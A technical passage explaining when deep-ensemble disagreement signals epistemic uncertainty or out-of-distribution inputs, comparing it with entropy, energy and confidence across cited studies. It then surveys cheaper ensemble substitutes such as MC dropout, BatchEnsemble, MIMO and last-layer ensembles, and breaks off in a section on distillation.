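Recalibrating the ensemble's average prediction changes its entropy but not the members' entropies, so the difference between them no longer measures disagreement. Calculating disagreement from the original probabilities and storing it separately from the recalibrated confidence avoids this problem.

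## What ensemble disagreement tells you, and when it misleads

Disagreement between ensemble members should be low where the training data determine the answer and high where they don't. This holds in simple, low-dimensional examples. In large image classifiers, though, the members' individual uncertainty is often a better sign of an unfamiliar input than their disagreement.

### Why members disagree

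Training starts from random weights and adjusts them to reduce the loss, like walking downhill in a landscape where each location is a setting of the weights and the height is the loss. The landscape has many valleys, so different starts lead to different solutions. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan argued for this explanation of deep ensembles in *Deep Ensembles: A Loss Landscape Perspective* (2019). Methods that vary the weights around a single solution explore only one valley.

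Two solutions can fit the training data equally well and still differ elsewhere. The functions

$$f(x) = x \qquad\text{and}\qquad g(x) = x + x(x-1)(x-2)$$

both pass exactly through the points (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2). At x = 1.5 they differ by 0.375, at x = 3 by 6 and at x = 4 by 24. The three points don't show which function is right, and the growing gap is a fair warning of that.

Trained networks are not guaranteed to behave this way. Reordering the units in a layer, together with their connections, changes the weights but not the function, so two networks can have very different weights and make identical predictions. Training may also favour the same kind of function from every starting point. Only experiments can show whether disagreement rises on unfamiliar inputs.

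### The Bayesian reading

Bayesian statistics offers a reason to expect that it will. One starts with a prior, a distribution over the weights before seeing any data, and updates it on the training data D to get a posterior. The prediction is an average over all settings of the weights θ, each counted according to its posterior probability:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, \theta)\, p(\theta \mid D)\, d\theta$$

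This integral is too large to compute for a modern network. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues presented deep ensembles as a non-Bayesian alternative, but Wilson and Izmailov argued in 2020 that an ensemble approximates the integral, with its members representing different regions of high posterior probability.

*Deep Ensembles from a Bayesian Perspective* (Hoffmann and Elster, 2021) works out what this requires for networks that predict numbers. The usual training loss is the negative log-likelihood plus a penalty of λ/2 times the sum of the squared weights. If the prior for each weight is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/λ, that penalty equals the negative log of the prior, up to a constant. Minimising the loss then maximises the posterior, so each trained member is at a local peak of the posterior. Replacing the posterior with equally weighted spikes at those peaks turns the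 integral into the plain average that an ensemble uses.

Hoffmann and Elster call the spikes a crude approximation. A real peak has width, because nearby weights fit the data almost as well, and ignoring that width can seriously understate epistemic uncertainty. They replace each spike with a normal distribution of variance γ_m. For a single output, the epistemic variance becomes

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_m (\mu_m - \bar\mu)^2 + \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \gamma_m \lVert J_m\rVert^2$$

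where J_m measures how strongly member m's output responds to changes in its last-layer weights. If three members predict 2, 3 and 4, the first term is 0.67. A second term of 0.3 would raise the total to 0.97. The correction needs no retraining, but it treats only the last layer as uncertain. It matters most to someone estimating the underlying curve. For someone forecasting one noisy observation, the noise may be so large that the correction makes little difference.

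In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) conclude that ensemble members are not true samples from the Bayesian posterior and that an ensemble is a biased approximation to Bayesian averaging. They fitted a Gaussian process, which permits exact Bayesian inference, to 25 noisy points between 0 and 5. Its posterior variance was much higher between −5 and 0, where it had no data, even when they compared places with the same amount of noise. Deep ensembles showed almost no such difference in their experiments on images. They take no position on whether ensembles should be interpreted as Bayesian.

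### A frequentist account

A frequentist asks how much a prediction would change if someone repeated the whole procedure with new data and new random numbers. Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, imitate this repetition with a bootstrap. They give the training examples random weights, train a network on the weighted data, and repeat. Unlike bagging, their preferred weighting gives every example some weight. They use the disagreement between the resulting networks as their estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

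Jain and Bates prove that this estimate approaches the Bayesian quantity as the training set grows. For two classes, both are approximately

$$\frac{\text{variance of the predicted probability}}{2p(1-p)}$$

where p is the true probability of the first class. A variance of 0.001 gives 0.002 nats if p is 0.5 and 0.011 nats if p is 0.95. The same spread counts for more in the second case because the true answer is nearly certain, so there is more left to learn. The variance shrinks in proportion to the number of training examples, and disagreement shrinks with it.

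The bootstrap estimate splits into a part due to resampling the data and a part due to random starts and data order. A deep ensemble keeps the data fixed, so it can capture only the second part. Jain and Bates report that the second part was larger across several classification tasks, which would explain why changing only the random seed works as well as it does.

The proofs that support reading disagreement as epistemic uncertainty assume that exactly one setting of the weights gives the true class probabilities. Neural networks violate the uniqueness assumption, because renumbering a network's hidden units changes the weights without changing its predictions. When a digit classifier is shown a letter Q, there are no true class probabilities for it to match, because none of the digit classes is correct. The theory therefore supports this reading of disagreement on familiar kinds of input,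 but gives little support for it on new classes.

### Does disagreement add anything to the members' own uncertainty?

Abe and colleagues tested this directly. They measured the uncertainty of a prediction as

$$U(p) = 1 - \sum_k p_k^2$$

which is the chance that two labels drawn independently from p would differ. For an ensemble it separates exactly into disagreement, here the variance of the members' probabilities, and the members' average uncertainty:

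$$U(\bar p) = \sum_k \text{Var}_m(p_{m,k}) + \frac{1}{M}\sum_m U(p_m)$$

If five members give the first of two classes probabilities of 0.99, 0.95, 0.5, 0.05 and 0.01, the total uncertainty is 0.5, of which 0.354 is variance between members and 0.146 is the members' average uncertainty.

They trained ten five-member ensembles on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet, each with a different network design. The shifted images came from newly collected versions of the original test sets, artificially corrupted test sets, and CINIC-10, a dataset with the same ten classes as CIFAR-10 but with photographs from ImageNet. As expected, the members' predictions varied more on shifted images.

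But the individual members were also less certain on those images, which alone could explain the increase. So Abe and colleagues compared familiar and shifted images on which the members had the same average uncertainty. The variance was then almost identical, differing by about 1% in their main examples. The entropy-based measure of disagreement gave the same result. The exceptions, such as one ensemble under the heaviest random noise, followed no consistent pattern across designs and corruptions.

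Variance can rise without adding information, as an invented example shows. Suppose the variance averages 0.02 on images where members are fairly certain and 0.10 where they are uncertain, whether or not the images are familiar. If members are uncertain on 10% of familiar images and 50% of shifted ones, the average variance is 0.028 on familiar images and 0.060 on shifted ones. The average more than doubles only because members are uncertain more often, so someone who already knew their uncertainty would learn nothing more from the variance about whether an image is familiar.

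Variance among an ensemble's members measures how much averaging their predictions helps. When the Brier score is a sum over classes, the ensemble's score equals its members' average score minus the variance, as in Krogh and Vedelsby's formula for squared error. To test whether a larger single network would improve on the same images, Abe and colleagues compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with one wider network of similar accuracy. Both were right on 94.3% of CIFAR-10 test images and about 86% of images in a newly collected test set. Their per-image improvements over a single ResNet-18 had a correlation of 0.81 on the original test set and 0.76 on the new one. A bigger network would therefore also tend to do better on inputs where the ensemble's members disagree strongly.

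The same held for performance under shift. Across hundreds of models, an ensemble did about as well on shifted images as single networks with the same performance on familiar images. Mixing different designs in one ensemble brought no extra benefit. The exception was expected calibration error (ECE) on the newly collected CIFAR-10 images, where ensembles did somewhat better than comparable single networks.

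Abe and colleagues compare ensembles with single networks that perform equally well on familiar data, and they acknowledge that such a network can be hard to train. Their results therefore don't necessarily conflict with Ovadia and colleagues' earlier finding that doubling the filters of a single network didn't help under medium or severe corruption. Ensembles are still a dependable way to improve predictions, but Abe and colleagues' results count against the idea that disagreement contains a separate warning of shift.

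All of their shifted test sets keep the original classes, so the experiments test covariate shift and do not show what happens when an input belongs to none of the classes the networks were trained on.

### Inputs from new classes

Xia and Bouganis (2022) tested that case in *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They trained five ResNet-50 networks on 200 ImageNet classes and ran them on nine collections of images from outside those classes, ranging from similar ImageNet classes to medical images and random noise. The table gives the FPR95, the percentage of out-of-distribution (OOD) images accepted as familiar, averaged over all nine collections and separately for four of them. Lower is better.

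| Score | Average of nine | Similar ImageNet classes | Caltech-45 | OpenImage-O | iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy, single network | 62.1 | 82.3 | 64.0 | 70.8 | 59.2 |
| Entropy of the averaged prediction | 58.0 | 80.9 | 60.0 | 67.8 | 57.2 |
| Average entropy of the members | 57.5 | 80.4 | 59.3 | 66.5 | 52.3 |
| Disagreement | 78.8 | 84.2 | 79.4 | 78.4 | 90.1 |
| Energy, single network | 47.7 | 82.6 | 54.3 | 62.2 | 46.2 |
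| Average energy of the members | 43.4 | 80.5 | 48.2 | 57.4 | 40.1 |

Ensemble disagreement was worse at detecting unfamiliar images than the entropy of a single network, which takes a fifth of the compute. On iNaturalist's nature photographs, disagreement missed 90% of the unfamiliar images, while entropy missed 59%. The gap in average AUROC was much smaller (0.835 for disagreement and 0.860 for entropy), so disagreement is weakest at the strict thresholds that a working detector needs.

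This happens because members can disagree strongly only when they are individually confident. Total entropy is at most ln K for K classes, so disagreement cannot exceed ln K minus the members' average entropy.

Suppose each of an ensemble's five members gives five classes a probability of 0.2 for a photograph of an unknown animal. The total entropy is 1.61 nats and the disagreement is zero. For an ambiguous photograph from a familiar class, three members give two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the other two members give them 0.1 and 0.9. The total entropy is only 0.68 nats, but the disagreement is 0.36 nats. Ranking by disagreement would therefore reject the familiar photograph first, while ranking by total entropy would correctly reject the unknown animal first.

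Xia and Bouganis also repeated the comparison on images for which the members were equally uncertain, as measured by their average entropy. The members again disagreed about as much on familiar images as on unfamiliar ones, though slightly more on photographs of textures. Abe and colleagues' finding therefore seems to extend to new classes, at least for image classifiers of this kind.

The ranking reversed on one collection, ImageNet-O, which consists of unfamiliar images selected because a trained network classified them with high confidence. Disagreement was the best score there, so it can catch some inputs that the members' own uncertainty misses. Xia and Bouganis suggest that disagreement did best because the members were each confident but in different answers, which fits their explanation of why it fails elsewhere.

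Xia and Bouganis argue that ensembles detect new classes better than single networks because of averaging rather than disagreement. In their account, each member is an imperfect detector, and averaging helps because members make mistakes on different inputs. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) of an averaged detector is never worse than the average NLL of the individual detectors. There is no such guarantee for AUROC or FPR95, but the table shows an improvement for both entropy and energy.

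Energy is the best score in the table. It is computed from the class scores z_k before the softmax:

$$E = -\ln \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

Scores of 2, 1 and 0 produce the same probabilities as scores of 12, 11 and 10, but the energies are −2.4 and −12.4 respectively. Energy therefore retains the overall size of the scores, which the softmax discards. This size tends to be smaller for unfamiliar images. Averaged energy still accepted 80% of images from similar ImageNet classes, so none of these measures solves near-OOD detection.

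### A clinical test with a different result

Disagreement did better than confidence on hospital records. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (Toure and Stephens, 2026) trained networks to predict whether a patient will die, using 44 measurements from 40,406 adult stays in intensive care. The study then tested whether uncertainty could be used to distinguish other adults from 5,357 newborns. For an ensemble of five networks, the AUROC was 0.752 using disagreement and 0.701 using softmax confidence.

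These figures come from a single ensemble, so they don't show how much the results depend on the random seeds. Toure and Stephens also trained a Bayesian neural network five times and compared many sets of weights sampled from it. Disagreement between the samples had an average AUROC of 0.802 (standard deviation 0.004), against 0.688 (standard deviation 0.030) for confidence. The advantage of disagreement is therefore unlikely to be an accident of one run, although a Bayesian network is a different method from a deep ensemble.

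Newborns also either survive or die, so this test involves a changed population, not a new class, and doesn't directly contradict the results on new ImageNet classes. The choice of measure is not the explanation either, since disagreement also had the lower AUROC on ImageNet. Using entropy as the baseline would have made no difference, because entropy and confidence rank predictions identically when there are two classes.

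A more likely reason is that the familiar inputs were already ambiguous. Forty-four measurements often don't determine whether a patient will live, and the Bayesian network's average confidence on adults was only about 0.75. Because only 8.6% of patients died, its training also gave deaths about twelve times the weight of survivals, which pushes the predictions for many survivors towards 0.5. Low confidence was therefore common among adults and a poor sign that a patient was a newborn. Disagreement leaves out the members' own uncertainty, and leaving it out helps when it comes mostly from ambiguous inputs. Most ImageNet photographs have a clear label, so there the members' own uncertainty is a useful warning that disagreement misses.

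The tests differ in other ways too. The hospital task has two classes and 44 inputs, which makes it closer to the small problems where disagreement behaves as expected. Toure and Stephens also set every newborn's age to the adult average, which removed an obvious clue but produced records that no real patient would have. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time, so the ambiguity explanation remains a hypothesis.

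### When all members make the same mistake

Disagreement cannot reveal an error that every member shares. For example, suppose cows almost always stand on grass in the training photographs, and camels on sand. Relying on the background reduces the loss from any random start, so all five members learn to do it. Each member then gives "camel" a probability of about 0.98 when shown a cow on a beach. The averaged confidence is also about 0.98 and the disagreement is close to zero, so neither score indicates the error.

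Adding members to the ensemble would not reveal or reduce a mistake that they all share. It would make the estimate of the variance more precise, but in Krogh and Vedelsby's formula a shared mistake is entirely in the squared error of the average prediction, which nobody can calculate without the true answer.

The many confident errors in the bacteria experiment by Ovadia and colleagues suggest that this happens in practice. For an ensemble to give a class a probability of 0.9, its members must give that class 0.9 on average, so in those cases they largely agreed on a wrong answer.

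Toure and Stephens describe a possible clinical example. They write that all the samples from their Bayesian network agreed on a near-zero risk of death for newborns, a population the network had never seen. But on average, the predictions varied more for newborns than for adults, so their description can apply only to some of the newborns. A low predicted risk may well have been correct for those newborns.

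Combining different designs may not help much, even though networks that process images differently might make different mistakes. Abe and colleagues found that mixed ensembles did no better on shifted images than their performance on familiar images predicted. Networks of any design can learn a bias that comes from the training data.

### Why disagreement shrinks as members grow

Kirsch (2025), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, describes a different failure, in which disagreement falls because the ensemble members are larger. He starts with a mathematically clear case, an ensemble whose members are themselves groups of M networks. Each group predicts the average of its networks' predictions. As M grows, every group's prediction approaches the average over all networks that the training procedure could produce, so disagreement between the groups goes to zero.

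If the probability that single networks give a class has a variance of 0.04, the averages of independent groups of eight have a variance of 0.005. No new data have arrived and the individual networks differ as much as before. Their disagreement is now inside the groups:

$$\text{total disagreement} = \text{disagreement between groups} + \text{average disagreement within groups}$$

Kirsch demonstrated the effect with 24 ResNet-50 networks trained on CIFAR-10, which he divided in different ways, from 24 groups of one to two groups of twelve. On images of house numbers, which the networks hadn't been trained on, disagreement between groups fell sharply as the groups grew, and the AUROC of disagreement slowly declined. Part of the fall in disagreement must come from having fewer groups, because disagreement between two groups can't exceed ln 2. But a small regression experiment kept the number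 of groups at ten, and disagreement still fell steeply as the groups grew from 1 network to 64.

He hypothesises that a large network is already an implicit ensemble. Each unit in a wide layer adds up signals from many others, which may work like averaging the predictions of many small networks. An ensemble of large networks would then behave like an ensemble of ensembles. This would also fit the finding by Abe and colleagues that using a larger network improves predictions on much the same images as using an ensemble does.

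Kirsch tested the hypothesis by training ensembles of simple networks on MNIST digits and making the members up to 128 times wider. The OOD data was Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing.

| Measure | Narrowest members | Widest members |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on digits | 97.97% | 98.50% |
| Average disagreement on digits | 0.040 | 0.010 |
| Average disagreement on clothing | 0.228 | 0.110 |
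| AUROC of disagreement | 0.824 | 0.848 |
| AUROC of entropy | 0.833 | 0.851 |

Widening the networks halved disagreement on clothing and reduced it on digits to a quarter of its earlier level, so the two became slightly easier to tell apart. However, someone who kept a threshold of 0.15 nats after widening the networks would miss many more unfamiliar inputs, because that threshold is well below the average disagreement on clothing with narrow networks but above it with wide ones.

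The MNIST figures also suggest that implicit averaging is only part of the cause. Regrouping a fixed set of networks leaves the total entropy unchanged and only moves disagreement inside the groups. In Kirsch's experiment, the gap in total entropy between clothing and digits fell from 0.48 to 0.28 nats as the member networks got wider, more than the fall in disagreement. The wider networks were apparently also more confident about clothing.

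Kirsch relates his hypothesis to the theory of infinitely wide networks, a connection he calls speculative. Under certain conditions in that theory, training leads to the same function from every random start. The connection depends on those conditions, because in the theory's usual form, some of the randomness in a network's starting function remains after training for inputs away from the training data.

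If the variety is hidden inside a large network, it might be recoverable. Kirsch divides trained networks into different sub-models and measures how much they disagree. He reports that this recovers epistemic uncertainty in simple networks and in large image classifiers, including ResNets and Vision Transformers. The method should be judged by whether its score ranks unfamiliar inputs above familiar ones. A higher score overall is not enough, because in the MNIST experiment detection improved while disagreement fell.

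### Which score to read

The right score depends on the decision it has to support.

| Purpose | Score to start with |
|---|---|
| Weighing costs and benefits with a probability | Averaged probabilities, recalibrated after averaging |
| Catching likely errors on known classes | Confidence or entropy of the averaged prediction |
| Detecting new classes in images | Average energy, or average member entropy if only probabilities are available |
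| Detecting a new population when familiar cases are often ambiguous | Disagreement, compared with confidence on held-out cases |
| Finding inputs on which members are confident but contradict one another | Disagreement |
| Choosing which examples to label next | Disagreement, because labelling purely ambiguous inputs teaches little |

Abe and colleagues warn against treating ensemble variance as a measure of epistemic uncertainty alone, because it rises and falls with the members' own uncertainty.

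The best uncertainty measure for catching errors can depend on the method that produces the predictions. Toure and Stephens graded photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease and passed the most uncertain ones to a doctor. They measured how often their models mistook the remaining serious cases for mild ones, averaged over different numbers of referrals. Disagreement gave a lower rate than entropy with their Bayesian network (0.436 against 0.604), but a higher rate with Monte Carlo dropout (0.425 against 0.249).

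Neither total entropy nor disagreement shows which classes are in doubt, and here some confusions are far more dangerous than others. Toure and Stephens therefore divide disagreement approximately into a contribution from each class:

$$C_k = \frac{\text{Var}(p_k)}{2\,\bar p_k}$$

Dividing the variance of each class's probability by its average keeps rare classes from disappearing, because the variance of a probability close to zero is always small. The score combines these contributions so that it is high only when predictions shift probability between a mild grade and a serious one. For five networks fine-tuned separately from one shared starting network, the measure of missed serious cases was 0.354 with ordinary disagreement and 0.223 with this score. To use the score, someone has to decide in advance which classes are dangerous to miss.

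## Cheaper substitutes for a full ensemble

A deep ensemble of M members takes M times as much computation to train and run as a single network, and M times as much storage. Which of these matters most depends on the use. A camera system that sorts parts on a conveyor belt has to classify each part before the next arrives, so it needs fast predictions but can tolerate a long training run. Someone who retrains a large network every week may care more about training time than prediction speed.

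The substitutes below differ in which computing resources they save. Most let ensemble members share weights or a training run, which can also make the members' predictions more alike.

### Several predictions from one training run

Dropout switches off a random selection of a network's units at each training step. Monte Carlo (MC) dropout also switches units off when the network makes predictions. It runs each input through the network several times with different random selections and averages the results. MC dropout needs about as much training and storage as a single network, but averaging M predictions still takes M runs.

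Suppose four units contribute 1, 1, 2 and −2 to a class score, for a total of 2. Dropout switches off half of them and doubles the rest to keep the average score unchanged. Keeping the first and third gives 6, while keeping the second and fourth gives −2. If each unit had contributed 0.5, every selection of two would give exactly 2. The spread of scores across selections therefore shows how much a prediction depends on particular units. This doesn't necessarily match how well the training data determine the prediction.

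A snapshot ensemble saves copies of one network at several points during training. The learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, falls until the network settles into a good solution. The program saves the weights, raises the rate sharply to push the network towards a different solution, then lowers it again. Training takes as long as it does for one network, but storing the copies and making predictions with them takes as much memory and computation as a full ensemble. The early snapshots tend to be inaccurate and the later ones similar to each other. Wen, Tran and Ba (2020) also point out in *BatchEnsemble* that the method needs a particular learning-rate schedule, which is incompatible with the one Transformers usually need.

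### Sharing most of the weights

BatchEnsemble, the method that Wen and colleagues propose, stores one weight matrix W per layer and gives each member i two short vectors, r_i and s_i. The member's own weights are

$$W_i = W \circ r_i s_i^{\top}$$

where ∘ multiplies matching entries. The weight from input a to output b is W_ab multiplied by the a-th entry of r_i and the b-th entry of s_i. If the shared weight is 0.5 and those entries are 1.2 and 0.5, this member's weight is 0.3. The matrix r_i s_i^⊤ has rank one, meaning that all its rows are multiples of a single row.

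A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, excluding biases. Five separate networks need five million weights for that layer. BatchEnsemble needs the million shared weights plus 2,000 per member, or 1,010,000 in total. The saving is smaller in narrow layers. With 32 inputs and 32 outputs, five members add 320 weights to the 1,024 shared ones, an increase of 31%.

The program multiplies the inputs by r_i, applies W, and multiplies the outputs by s_i. It never has to build the separate matrices, and a graphics processor can handle all members in one batch. Wen and colleagues report that four members together need about a third of the prediction time and memory of four separate networks.

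The savings in training time may be much smaller. If the members divide each batch of examples between them, each sees only part of the data. In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026) instead repeated every example for all four members. Training then took 61 minutes, compared with 75 for a deep ensemble and 15 for a single network.

### Several inputs in one network

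Multi-input multi-output (MIMO) networks fit several members into one network of ordinary size. *Training Independent Subnetworks for Robust Prediction* (Havasi, Jenatton and colleagues, 2020) describes the method, which changes only the first layer, so that it takes M images at once, and the last, so that it makes M predictions. During training the images are chosen at random, such as a dog, a ship and a frog, and each output has to classify its own image. The ship and the frog contain no information about the dog's label, so the first output learns to ignore them. To make a prediction, the program feeds in M copies of the same image and averages the outputs.

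This works because large networks have spare capacity. Havasi and colleagues cite evidence that removing 70–80% of a network's connections need not hurt its performance, and they suggest that three or four ensemble members can fit in one network. When they varied one input at a time, almost every internal unit responded to only one of the inputs. The extra layers added 0.03% to the network's 36 million weights.

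Separate inputs are essential for making the members' predictions differ. Havasi and colleagues also tried an ordinary network with several output layers, but the layers made nearly identical predictions because they all used the same features. BatchEnsemble's members differed more but were still noticeably correlated, while MIMO's members differed about as much as independently trained networks.

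Thuy and Benoit (2024), in *Fast and Reliable Uncertainty Quantification with Neural Network Ensembles*, compared these methods on computer-generated images of industrial parts. They trained LeNet-5, a small image classifier with 80,865 weights, on five kinds of part. The table gives each method's computing requirements as multiples of those for a single network.

| Method | Accuracy | NLL | Training time | Prediction time | Weights stored |
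|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 97.7% | 0.105 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Deep ensemble, 8 members | 98.5% | 0.044 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Snapshot ensemble, 8 members | 97.2% | 0.105 | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| BatchEnsemble, 8 members | 98.7% | 0.050 | 1.85 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| MIMO, 3 members | 96.6% | 0.106 | 1.5 | 1.15 | about 1 |

MIMO was less accurate than a single network, probably because LeNet-5 has little capacity to spare. BatchEnsemble was slightly more accurate than the deep ensemble, though its NLL was slightly higher. Its members also disagreed about as much as the deep ensemble's did on ten kinds of part missing from the training data. When Thuy and Benoit mixed familiar and unfamiliar parts and rejected the most uncertain predictions, BatchEnsemble did better than the deep ensemble at every threshold.

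### The dispute over BatchEnsemble

Zamyatin and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion. They trained a ResNet-18, a much larger image classifier, on CIFAR-10 and tested it on ordinary test images, heavily corrupted ones (CIFAR-10-C) and photos of house numbers (SVHN). Each ensemble had four members, and they averaged the results over five runs.

| Measure | Single network | MC dropout | BatchEnsemble | Deep ensemble |
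|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | 94.1% | 93.6% | 93.8% | 95.2% |
| ECE, CIFAR-10 | 0.034 | 0.021 | 0.032 | 0.007 |
| Accuracy, corrupted | 55.8% | 57.8% | 54.7% | 57.5% |
| ECE, corrupted | 0.323 | 0.251 | 0.308 | 0.206 |
| AUROC, house numbers | 0.893 | 0.884 | 0.888 | 0.924 |
| Disagreement, CIFAR-10 | – | 0.022 | 0.002 | 0.037 |
| Disagreement, corrupted | – | 0.088 | 0.008 | 0.176 |
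| Disagreement, house numbers | – | 0.122 | 0.010 | 0.277 |

BatchEnsemble's members disagreed only about a twentieth as much as the deep ensemble's, and its other results were close to a single network's. In a simpler test on MNIST digits, its members made nearly identical predictions even on corrupted digits and pictures of clothing. Their weights pointed in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity close to 1.

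Zamyatin and colleagues also prove that BatchEnsemble can represent only a tiny fraction of the weight settings available to separate networks. If three weights in a two-by-two layer are 2, 3 and 4 times as large in one member as in another, the fourth must be 6 times as large. This restriction alone doesn't explain the lack of disagreement, because dropout in a fully connected layer is a special case of the same formula, with each entry of r_i either zero or a fixed constant, and MC dropout's predictions do vary. More likely, training makes BatchEnsemble's vectors too similar in effect.

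*Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (Blørstad, Mostein and colleagues, 2026) tested ten-member ensembles of small networks on five tables of data and two time series. BatchEnsemble generally matched the deep ensemble. On several datasets even a single network did about as well, so matching the deep ensemble there is weak evidence that BatchEnsemble can replace it. The California housing data are more informative, because BatchEnsemble clearly outperformed a single network. When the test set included extreme values missing from training, the typical error rose from about 0.10 to 0.54 for a single network, but only to 0.18 for both BatchEnsemble and the deep ensemble.

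BatchEnsemble's members still disagreed much less than the deep ensemble's on the shifted housing data, with a variance between members of 0.073 compared with 0.386. More disagreement was not necessarily better, because both methods overstated their uncertainty and the deep ensemble did so by more. An error of 0.18 is about 0.03 when squared, while the total predicted variance was 0.111 for BatchEnsemble and 0.417 for the deep ensemble. On the breast cancer data, BatchEnsemble's members disagreed more than the deep ensemble's.

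The studies differ in several ways that might explain the conflict:

| Study | Network | Members | Training | BatchEnsemble result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | ResNet-32 and others | 4 in the main comparison | 250–375 epochs | Close to a deep ensemble |
| Thuy and Benoit | LeNet-5 | 8 | 50% more epochs than a single network | Close to a deep ensemble |
| Zamyatin and colleagues | ResNet-18 | 4 | 75 epochs | Close to a single network |
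| Blørstad and colleagues | Two layers of 32 units | 10 | 500 epochs | Close to a deep ensemble |

Zamyatin and colleagues attribute the difference from the original results largely to Wen and colleagues' use of wider, deeper networks and longer training. Network size is an unlikely explanation, since LeNet-5 and the networks of Blørstad and colleagues are far smaller than a ResNet-18, but training time may still explain the difference.

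Blørstad and colleagues suggest that BatchEnsemble works poorly in convolutional networks, which reuse the same small filters across an image. They acknowledge that this doesn't explain the MNIST result, which came from a network without convolutions. It also doesn't fit the result for LeNet-5, a convolutional network in which BatchEnsemble worked well. Convolutions may still contribute to the problem. When Zamyatin and colleagues varied the filters themselves instead of rescaling whole channels, disagreement on house numbers rose from 0.010 to 0.043 and AUROC from 0.888 to 0.911, but accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 93.1%.

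The starting values of the vectors are a more promising explanation. Zamyatin and colleagues drew them from a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5. The average squared entry is then 1.25, so two members' weights in a large layer start with a cosine similarity of about 1/1.25², or 0.64. Blørstad and colleagues started with random signs (+1 or −1), which gives a similarity of about zero. Flipping a sign can switch a ReLU unit on or off, while a positive factor on its output only changes how strongly it responds. Thuy and Benoit note that random signs often produce more varied members. Retraining the ResNet-18 with random signs, and separately for more epochs, would test both explanations.

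In small networks, each member also has proportionally more weights of its own. In the housing experiment, each member's additional weights came to about 16% of a single network, compared with 0.1% in the ResNet-18. But the share was about 2% in the MNIST network, more than in LeNet-5, and the MNIST network's members were still nearly identical, so the number of separate weights can't be the whole explanation.

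### Building an ensemble from a finished network

A last-layer ensemble trains several output layers, called heads, on the feature vectors of one network and leaves the rest unchanged. A prediction needs only one pass through the large shared part, but the heads tend to learn the same function. With fixed features and linear heads, the usual training loss has no separate minima, so heads that start from different points make more similar predictions the longer they train.

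Gillis and colleagues (2026), in *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles*, try to keep the heads different by adding a penalty to the loss. Each head first computes a short list of D numbers from the shared features. For K heads and N examples, these lists form a table Z with N rows and KD columns, which they centre so that each column averages zero. The penalty is

$$\frac{1}{KD}\left\lVert \frac{1}{N}Z^{\top}Z - I \right\rVert^2$$

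where I is the identity matrix. It is smallest when the columns are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1. An older method instead pushes the heads' weights apart, but different weights can still produce the same predictions.

The table compares 32 heads on one ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The ensembles use disagreement as their score, and the last row uses the distance to the nearest training examples.

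| Score | Near-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD AUROC | Near-OOD FPR95 | Far-OOD FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence, no ensemble | 0.859 | 0.909 | 53.1% | 28.2% |
| Ordinary heads | 0.812 | 0.858 | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Heads with dissimilar weights | 0.843 | 0.892 | 76.9% | 34.3% |
| Heads with the covariance penalty | 0.858 | 0.912 | 66.3% | 28.8% |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.887 | 0.934 | 43.0% | 21.8% |

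The covariance penalty improved on both other kinds of last-layer ensemble, but only brought detection up to roughly the level of softmax confidence, which needs no extra heads. It also improved calibration, reducing the ECE from 0.044 with dissimilar weights to 0.008. On a larger network, it raised far-OOD AUROC from 0.922 to 0.946 but slightly worsened calibration.

Gillis and colleagues compared the method with a deep ensemble of ten networks on a weaker classifier, with an accuracy of about 81%. The covariance penalty raised the variance between members from 0.00005 to 0.009, compared with 0.022 for the deep ensemble. It also reduced the ECE from 0.135 to 0.090, compared with 0.035 for the deep ensemble. But despite the members' greater disagreement, the method detected near-OOD inputs less well than a single network's confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.591 compared with 0.623. The deep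 ensemble reached 0.666.

Quint (2026), in *Perturb and Correct*, makes members by damaging a trained network and repairing it. The method randomly changes the weights of one hidden layer, then refits the next layer so that its outputs match the original ones on a set of training examples. If h(x) is the original output of the hidden layer and h̃(x) is the changed one, the refitted weights W̃ and constants b̃ minimise

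$$\sum_{x}\lVert \tilde W\tilde h(x)+\tilde b-(Wh(x)+b)\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert \tilde W-W\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert \tilde b-b\rVert^2$$

The λ terms keep the repair close to the original weights. No labels are needed for it.

For example, take a network that computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 2) and was trained on inputs between 0 and 1. Suppose the random change turns the two units into ReLU(1.25x) and ReLU(1.5x − 2). On the training inputs, the second unit outputs zero both before and after the change, so the repair can restore the original outputs by multiplying the first unit's output by 0.8. At x = 4, which is outside the training range, the original network gives 6 and the repaired network gives 8.

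Quint tested the method on CIFAR-10, using the entropy of the averaged prediction as the score. Its near-OOD FPR95 was 33.1%, against 40.4% for a deep ensemble of five, and its far-OOD FPR95 was 18.2% against 19.5%. The AUROC differences were under half a percentage point. The deep ensemble was more accurate, at 96.6% compared with 95.6%. Making the new members took at most about 100 seconds after 8,010 seconds of ordinary training. Every member still has to process the input, so prediction takes as much compute as with a deep ensemble unless the members share the layers before the first change.

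The results were less consistent elsewhere. The method had the best average rank for detecting unfamiliar behaviour in 11 simulated robot environments, but in a separate test on a humanoid robot its AUROC was 0.343, worse than chance. On ImageNet, with a pretrained Vision Transformer, its AUROC was 0.765 on near-OOD images and 0.879 on far-OOD images. The repair helped, since the same random changes without it gave 0.725 and 0.844. However, a detector based on distance in feature space did better, with 0.788 and 0.926.

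### Copying an ensemble into one network

Distillation trains a new network, the student, to reproduce the predictions of an existing ensemble. If p̄ is the ensemble's average prediction and q is the student's, the usual loss is

$$-\sum_k \bar p_k \ln q_k$$

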